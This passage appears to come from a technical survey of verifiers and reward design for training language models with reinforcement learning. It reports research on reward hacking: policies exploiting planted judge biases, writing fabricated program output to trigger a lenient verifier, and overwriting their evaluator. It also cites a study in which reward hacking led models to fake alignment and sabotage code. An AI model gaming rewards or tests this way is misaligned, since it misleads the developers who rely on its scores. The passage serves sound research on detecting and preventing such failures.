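One RubricHub criterion requires a reply to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge might wrongly credit a reply that mentions the increase but not the dilution, one that only implies the claim, or one that discusses blood in pregnancy in general terms. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into these three types. Partly met criteria made up 36.0%, unstated content 34.6% and imprecise matches 29.4%. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

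A weak judge costs much less to run, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The study by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests at least one limit to that claim. In both weak-judge runs, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score peaked, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have known when to stop training.

A proposed warning signal needs no second judge. The policy writes replies with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those replies with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the policy already writes as if it had the rubric. This signal followed the panel's score closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak.

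In the same test, the medical model had learned to satisfy little of the rubric without seeing it. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its prompt included the criteria, but after training with the weak judge, the model never scored above 0.38 without them.

### A better score for a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the policy from the strong-judge medical run with the model before training. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

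| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A specification error probably caused this reversal. Judge error cannot explain it, because the same models did the grading both times. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about avoiding false statements or other faults carried only 8.6%. Listing what a good medical reply should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

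The policy changed in the direction that these weights reward. The share of content criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria about avoiding faults it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its replies grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims. The link between the weights and these changes is only a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on a rebalanced rubric to test the explanation.

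The judgments without a rubric also favor one kind of answer, because the judges were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate reply. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favors the untrained model, and no human experts compared the two sets of replies. The same training had improved the model's performance on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. Whether the policy got better or worse therefore depends on what the designer meant by a good answer.

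The judges without a rubric rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall on HealthBench's questions, compared with 1.02 points lower on the original questions. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller drop to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. But the model was never trained on those rubrics, and these judges did not see them. A simpler explanation is that replies to HealthBench questions grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

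A stronger judge still helped. When one judge rated answers without a rubric, the overall decline in medicine was 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. To reduce the remaining decline, a designer has to change the rubric, for example by penalizing false or irrelevant content. How the rubric is written also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics based on a reference answer, and 32.0 when trained with rubrics written without one.

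### Biases planted on purpose

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. One judge scored each reply with a rubric, and another looked for a chosen feature:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

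The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the reply itself and a particular layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. They considered exploitation to have started at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring replies.

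The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table describes the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in successful and unsuccessful replies, and a value below 1 means it was more common in unsuccessful ones.

| Tasks | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
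| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On both sets of tasks, the policy took longer to exploit features with lower odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good replies it appears in. A feature that appears mostly in bad replies loses reward on the rubric, so the policy needs more exploration to learn that the feature is rewarded. There were only six runs, but the order was the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

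The policy never exploited blessings on VerInstruct or layout on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced them there by chance. In five of the six runs where the policy exploited a feature, the feature spread quickly once this began. The exception was the layout, which may have been hard for the policy to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

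Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most natural biases, so the step numbers are a poor guide to when a real judge would fail.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs by comparing early and late replies. Its better version located the start of exploitation within six steps of the reference range in all six runs, without access to the separate scores or the bonus. Monitors that read each step's replies in isolation missed three of the six. Cruder failures are easier to spot, such as the cases in Gupta and Joshi's survey where judges approved answers with no content and training runs collapsed onto such answers.

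### Hiding part of the rubric

If a rubric stays the same throughout training, a policy can learn one template that satisfies its general criteria in every reply. For instance, a bulleted summary at the top may count as "well-organized" whatever it contains. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this with Rubric Dropout. At each training step, a program removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, leaving at least three, and computes the score from those that remain. All rollouts for the same prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric so that GRPO can compare them fairly.

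On average, dropout only rescales a reply's lead over its group, and GRPO's standardization cancels the rescaling. But dropout also adds noise, and it adds more when the lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose two replies each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first reply and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, for why narrow tricks should be harder to learn.

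In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the models' replies to questions from other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. For the 8-billion-parameter medical model trained without dropout, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same replies kept rising to 72%.

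The table gives Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

| Model | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the average, and it helped more in science, but it only slowed the decline. The 8-billion-parameter science model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peaks were similar, at 67.5% and 69.8%, so stopping near the peak would have helped much more than dropout did. However, dropout needs no extra calls to a judge, while finding the peak requires a better judge or another warning signal, and Claude costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

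Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one can keep rewarding a trick after the other is removed. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, so the requirement is removed 50% of the time. It did better than ordinary dropout in both domains and at every model size.

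Removing too much of the rubric also lowered the score in the medical runs, where 60% dropout scored half a point below no dropout. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which rollouts differed most, as the rival method POW3R does, scored 27.0%, also below the unchanged rubric. All these comparisons use one run per setting.

Rubric Dropout mainly makes the existing criteria harder to exploit. It cannot add a missing penalty for false claims, so it would not fix a rubric with the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

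### The probability of a reference answer

Some questions outside mathematics have a short reference answer that can be worded in many ways. Developers can use a model to compare the policy's answer with the reference, as in mathematics. They can also do without a judge and count reasoning as good if it makes the reference answer probable.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. It works as follows:

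1. The policy writes its reasoning.
2. A program puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go.
3. The policy computes how probable that text is after the question and the reasoning.
4. That probability is the reward.

If the reference is the only correct string, VeriFree's reward equals exact match on average. Suppose that after a certain line of reasoning, the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time. Exact match gives that reasoning a reward of 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time. VeriFree's training signal is less noisy because the reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples.

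VeriFree also trains the policy to produce the reference answer, with a weight proportional to the same probability. To explain the weighting, Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the policy's reasoning ends in "a total of 7 apples" but the reference answer is 6. Earlier methods would train the policy to answer 6 after that reasoning, which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree trains it only very weakly to do so, because 6 is improbable after that sentence.

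On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% before training, 65.9% after training with a model that compares answers with references, and 67.2% with VeriFree. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored almost the same. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that with VeriFree, the policy learns nothing from a reference answer to which it gives almost no probability.

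Long answers are a problem for VeriFree because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and one unlikely token can make that product tiny. Zhou and colleagues kept only answers of fewer than seven tokens. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead. In its example, raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05, while the other two stay at 0.7 and 0.9, multiplies the product by five (from 0.0063 to 0.0315) but barely changes the average (from 0.54 to 0.55). RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that the policy gets no reward for an answer that was already likely.

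To test this reward, Yu and colleagues had people label model answers as correct or incorrect, then measured how often each reward ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one for the same question (0.5 is chance). On general questions, a rule-based verifier scored 0.61 and a model trained to compare answers scored 0.69. Gupta and Joshi put RLPR's figure at about 0.90. The test used only 50 general questions. The gains in training were smaller, with Qwen2.5-7B averaging 53.6% across seven benchmarks with RLPR, 52.6% with rules, 52.0% with the comparison model and 49.4% with VeriFree.

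The reference answer is essential to these methods because a policy can't raise the probability of a fixed answer just by making its own response more repetitive. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment that instead added a bonus for the probability of the policy's own response. The policy learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

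But scoring against a fixed reference gives too little credit to paraphrases. Suppose the reference answer is "It increases." After one line of reasoning, the policy would write "It goes up" 80% of the time, "It increases" 10% of the time and something wrong 10% of the time. After another, it would write "It increases" half the time and something wrong the other half. The first line of reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the second only 50%, but VeriFree gives them rewards of 0.1 and 0.5 because it counts only the probability of the reference wording. Averaging over tokens reduces the problem, since the two phrases share a word, but does not remove it.

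One remedy is to list several correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that this helped slightly on mathematics problems. The benefit could be larger for answers in ordinary language, which allows many more rewordings than mathematical notation, but the list would also be harder to complete. *DARL* (2026) rewards alternative answers that are consistent with the reference. With the same base model, it scored 1.8 points higher than RLPR on GPQA's science questions and 7.0 points higher on the 2024 AIME. AIME answers are whole numbers, so better treatment of paraphrases is unlikely to explain the larger gain.

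## What wrong verdicts do to training

A verifier's error rate poorly predicts how much its errors harm training. Incomplete tests for short Python programs inflated the training reward by 8 points but barely affected the trained model. In another case, a mathematics judge that had improved on a fixed set of answers later rewarded its policy for writing "{". Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies in their survey that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

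*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors. A random error is equally likely for all correct outputs, and equally likely for all wrong ones. A systematic error depends on the question or on features of the output, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to cause or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

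### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a verifier makes only random errors, with a false positive rate FP and a false negative rate FN. It accepts a correct output with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP. On average, a correct output therefore earns more than a wrong one by this amount, known as Youden's index:

J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that guesses at random has a J of 0. A verifier that accepts everything also has a J of 0, although it has no false negatives. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any reward that correct and wrong outputs receive equally and leaves only the difference between their rewards.

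Gupta and Joshi report the error rates of two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The figures come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

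GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the result slightly. When the policy solves a task half the time and the group is large, the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by 2.00 with a perfect verifier, 1.80 with the rule and 1.02 with the judge, so the judge cuts the signal by about half.

To calculate J, a developer needs the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, which differs from the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In Zhu and Choi's text-to-SQL training run, VeriEQL refuted 32.8% of the queries that had earned a reward. Suppose that these were the only wrong queries rewarded and that the verifier rejected no correct ones. If 60 of every 100 rollouts earn a reward, about 20 of those are wrong, as are all 40 that earn none. The false positive rate is then 20/60, or about 33%. If 80 of every 100 earn a reward,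 about 26 of those are wrong, as are the other 20, so the rate is 26/46, or about 57%. J is 0.67 in the first case and 0.43 in the second, although the share of rewarded queries that are wrong is the same.

### Flipping verdicts at random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J implies for a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy answers a task correctly with probability p, and training changes p at this rate:

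rate of change of p = η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Here η sets the size of the updates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The value of p rises toward 1 if J is positive, falls toward 0 if J is negative, and has no tendency to move if J is 0. The last factor is zero when p is 0, so the policy cannot learn a task it never solves.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdict on each rollout independently. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs per setting after 1,410 steps.

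| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow J closely, including the sharp change at zero. The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. But their equation suggests that the danger depends on how good the policy is. For a task the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the average lead of correct rollouts in groups of eight is about 0.75 with only the false negatives and 0.60 with only the false positives. For a task it solves 87.2% of the time, the two figures swap. False negatives may therefore do more harm than false positives late in training.

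Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow learning but don't change the final result as long as J is positive. Their runs were too short to confirm this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction with two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Sampling many more rollouts per problem did not close the accuracy gap between noisy and clean training. One possible reason is the penalty that GRPO often includes for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. With this penalty, p in Rad and colleagues' equation settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the effect of the reward, so p settles at a lower value however long training lasts.

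Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report much greater tolerance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped either all the verdicts on a problem or none of them. With 40% of problems flipped, which gives a J of only 0.2, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to zero with 30% of problems flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Llama's weaker reasoning.

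Flipping every verdict in a group together does less damage than flipping verdicts individually, as Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) explain in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. Flipping all eight verdicts reverses these signs. If this happens 10% of the time, the correct rollout's average advantage is 0.9 × 2.65 − 0.1 × 2.65, or +2.12. If each verdict is instead flipped independently 10% of the time, the average is about +1.86, because a wrong rollout is often rewarded too.

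The difference is greater when all eight rollouts are wrong. Flipping the whole group gives every rollout a reward of 1, so GRPO still gets no signal. With individual flips, at least one wrong rollout has a 57% chance of earning a reward and being reinforced. These false signals have no consistent direction, but they add noise to the updates.

Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of flip by training Qwen3-8B on the MBPP programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. The clean run finished with an average validation reward of 0.884. With a 10% chance of flips, the reward was 0.883 when they flipped whole groups, 0.863 when they flipped all the test results of individual rollouts and 0.852 when they flipped individual test results. The last two figures come from only two runs each. With whole-group flips of up to 20%, the average reward fell by no more than one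 percentage point, although the 95% interval at 20% includes a drop of nearly three.

This explains part of the gap between Rad and colleagues' results and those of Lv and colleagues. Lv and colleagues had argued the opposite, that flipping individual outputs only makes rewards sparser and so has little effect on the final result, but reported no run that tested this. Their policy was also larger, and they used an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group mean. The effect of flips depends on the rest of the training setup too. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), Gupta and Joshi report that individual flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in training with a drift penalty but no clipping of large updates. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

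### One word that ruins training

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic verifier errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always compute correctly. They introduced one error at a time into the verifier and trained Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 for 500 steps. The accuracy figures in the table are from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Planted error | Result |
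|---|---|
| None | 85.6% accuracy |
| Random flips | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts any output with the word "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts any output with the word "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

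The two words had different effects because the policy learned a different behavior with each. With "Certainly!", it learned to open with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every output contained the word, every rollout earned the reward and learning stopped. With "python", the policy learned to write a short program and make up the program's output. In one example, it gave −33.05 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

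This collapse could not have been predicted from J. The "python" verifier accepted every correct answer, so J could not fall below zero, and under the theory of random errors the worst outcome would then be no learning. But that theory treats each task separately. A likely explanation is that on sums the policy could not solve, only outputs containing "python" earned a reward, so GRPO reinforced the habit of writing fake programs, which then spread to sums the policy could have solved.

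A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. The verifier that accepted close answers accepted them on both sides of the true value. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the tolerance to one side, it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but accuracy after training was lower, especially for OLMo. The one-sided reward probably taught the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

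Systematic false negatives did much less harm, even when they were nearly universal. When a verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that caused language-detection errors. Both then improved at arithmetic. Models can adapt this way only if the verifier accepts some form of the correct answer. If it rejects everything in one subject, the policy gets no training signal on that subject.

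### What decides whether an error catches on

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases to find out which were dangerous. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and calculated its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the phrase would have under a perfect verifier. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, with advantages of +1, and two are wrong, with advantages of −1. If the phrase appears in one correct rollout and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.33.

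| | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Accuracy stalls | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare before training | The phrase can spread along with correct answers, and accuracy stalls | The phrase dies out |

A rare phrase that accompanies wrong answers disappears during training because it seldom earns a reward, while better outputs earn rewards regularly. The verifier also has to make an error consistently for the policy to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi note that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

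A wrong answer key likewise matters only if the policy can produce a matching output, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out. If the key has 7 where the right answer is 12 and the policy never writes 7, the problem gives no signal. If the policy often makes the mistake that leads to 7, training reinforces that mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang (2026) in which the wrong keys came from the model's own errors. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

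These conditions help explain why errors had such different effects across domains.

| Domain | Fault | What the policy can do | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | The verifier accepts a list of labels | List the labels on any puzzle | The real score stalls |
| Mathematics, rule | The verifier rejects unfamiliar notation | Change its notation | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final score |
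| Mathematics, fine-tuned judge | The judge accepts "{" | Write "{" every time | Real accuracy falls |
| Database queries | The reference omits DISTINCT | Omit it too | The policy learns the mistake |
| Programs | The tests miss a bug | Keep a bug that it already tends to write | Higher reward, little measured harm |
| Formal proofs | The statement is false | Nothing | No signal |
| Open-ended answers | The rubric rarely penalizes false claims | Write longer replies with more claims | Higher rubric score, more errors |

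The result for programs only partly fits the theory of random errors. Zhang notes that weak tests still separate right programs from wrong ones on average, so J is positive and wrong programs should become rarer. The share of false positives fell slightly for one of the three models but stayed flat for the other two.

Finding an exploit can also take several tries. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes experiments in which a policy could overwrite its evaluator. In one of them, the policy's first attempts failed and it went back to solving tasks. It later tried again and succeeded, and then it cheated in 99.9% of its rollouts and only 1.2% of its programs worked. Policies began cheating most readily when rewards for honest solutions were scarce, so a task that is too hard for the policy may also make cheating more likely.

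### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, a formula can undo random errors on average. Cai and colleagues call their version of this the backward correction:

corrected reward = (reward − FP) / J

With the MATH-500 judge's error rates, an accepted output gets a corrected reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. A correct output passes 83.8% of the time, so its average reward is 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67, or 1. A wrong output's average reward is 0, so both averages match the true rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) used the same idea for rewards with any number of levels.

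Under GRPO, the correction has to come after the group comparison, because standardizing the rewards would cancel it. It also becomes unstable when J is small. With a J of 0.1, it multiplies every reward, and the noise in it, by ten.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, FN. It reweights the updates so that their average direction matches that of clean training. One such weighting gives accepted outputs the weight FN and rejected outputs the weight −(1 − FN). The weights then average to zero for correct outputs and to −J for wrong ones, so on average training lowers the probability of only the wrong ones. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that it rechecks about 10% of them.

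Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates both error rates from a small set of labeled answers, and its correction raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points with reward models.

Both methods assume that a verifier is equally likely to reject any correct output and equally likely to accept any wrong one. On Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, the forward correction failed even when given the true error rates. No one has tested either method against an exploitable false positive, but both use only the reward, so they treat two accepted rollouts in a group alike, even if one is correct and the other contains a trigger word.

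Occasional access to a better verifier can help where a formula cannot. When Egashira and colleagues used the true verifier for one step in ten, runs that would have stalled kept improving. They had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

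### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve even when its reward ignores the answer, although such a reward has a J of 0 and should teach it nothing. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answer. It reached 70.2% on MATH-500, but its score later fell as its reasoning grew too long to finish.

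Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO's limits on large updates may favor habits that the model already has. For this model, they include a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
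- **Model strength.** Some researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains from random rewards in strong models outside the Qwen family.

The gains were small or negative for Llama and OLMo 2, and they mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Contamination therefore probably explains much of the effect on MATH-500, though it does not explain gains in other model families. The dispute also affects the experiments with random flips, since Lv and colleagues' most striking result uses a Qwen model and MATH-500. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. A control run with random rewards would show how much of a gain comes from the verdicts.

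### Verifiers that get worse as the policy improves

J can also change because the policy's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of a verifier that worked without reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, so the upper limit on its J fell from 0.68 to 0.17. It also wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The test did not involve training, but J would probably fall in the same way as a policy improved and moved on to harder problems.

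Plesner and colleagues used language models as judges to predict whether each program would pass its tests, and used the predictions as the training reward. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's real validation reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the real validation reward peaked at 0.871 and finished at 0.869. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct programs, so measuring false negatives alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

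The accuracy of a reward model or judge before training still gives a rough indication of how well the policy will turn out. On open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues found little difference between policies trained with reward models that were 85% and 75% accurate, but a policy trained with a 65% accurate model did much worse. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

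### Cheating that spreads beyond the task

Wrong rewards can affect behavior that the verifier never checks. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with uncorrected noise, its score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users, faking agreement with its training goals and trying to sabotage code. Standard safety training on chat conversations restored good behavior in chat, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

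Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehavior, and more varied safety training helped. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehavior did not develop. This suggests that the misbehavior came partly from learning to cheat in a context where the model understood cheating to be wrong. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can lead to wider misbehavior, but it doesn't measure how often a model would discover the tricks unaided, because this model was told about them in advance.

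Cheating can also pass from one model to another through training data. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned to imitate worked solutions, only 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the solutions that failed a check of real correctness prevented this. Filtering by the original reward would not have been enough, because the cheating solutions had earned it.

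## One interface for many verifiers

A developer who wants one model to solve puzzles, write queries and prove theorems has to connect very different verifiers to the same training program. The usual solution is a shared interface. Each domain keeps its own verifier, but the training program calls them all the same way, passing in a task and an output and getting back a number. The training algorithm then needs no domain-specific code.

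### Tasks that carry their own checks

Reasoning Gym, the puzzle library from Stojanovski and colleagues, has more than 100 task generators, each with its own scoring function. They cover areas including algebra, geometry, graphs, logic and games. Each generator produces new problems on demand, and its settings control their difficulty, for example by changing the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word.

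A common interface makes it easy to train on one kind of task and test on another. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on algorithmic tasks, and its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9%. Training on algebra or on games lowered the model's ARC score from 6.5% to a little over 4%. They also trained a model to spell words backward, starting with three-letter words and adding a letter whenever its performance passed 70%. This model learned faster and ended with a higher score than one that saw all lengths from the start.

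Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, apply this idea to 400 hand-built environments. They define an environment as a triple:

environment = (input template, problem generator, verifier)

In a sorting task, the template is an instruction with a gap for the numbers, the generator fills the gap with random numbers, and the verifier compares the output with the result of a sorting program. Some verifiers can check an answer without solving the problem. A path that visits every point of a graph exactly once can be very hard to find, but a program can check a proposed path in one pass. For integrals, the generator picks a function, stores it as the answer, and gives the policy only its derivative. The verifier should also accept answers that differ from the stored function by a constant, since these are correct too.

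Each environment starts at its easiest level. When the policy gets at least 90% of its rollouts right at the hardest level so far, the program adds a harder one, and it eventually drops the easiest. Whether the policy advances also depends on the verifier's false negative rate. If a verifier rejects 12% of correct answers, even a perfect policy scores about 88% and will usually stay at the same level.

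Zeng and colleagues tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving much under its original RLVR training. Training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation.

### Shared libraries

*Verifiers* (Brown, 2025) is a general library for building environments. The company Prime Intellect now maintains it. In Prime Intellect's earlier description, an environment has a dataset of tasks, a harness that gives the model its tools and sandbox, and a reward function or rubric. "Rubric" here means a set of reward functions, with or without a judge.

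The latest stable version, 0.4.1, came out on November 3, 2026, and the design has changed. According to Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub*, a "taskset" now holds the tasks together with their tools, metrics and rewards. The harness is a separate program, which can be an existing coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code. A developer can therefore test the same tasks and rewards with a different agent. The environment sets how many agents work on a task, in what order, and how the results are judged.

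NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's counterpart, puts the verifier in a "resources server", which also manages the task's tools and data. According to NVIDIA's *Resources Server*, every such server has a `verify()` function that returns the reward and may call a judge to compute it. The server also keeps parallel rollouts separate, so one rollout's changes to a database can't affect another's verdict. NVIDIA's *Build Verifiers* describes a second type of server for tasks that need a reward after every step.

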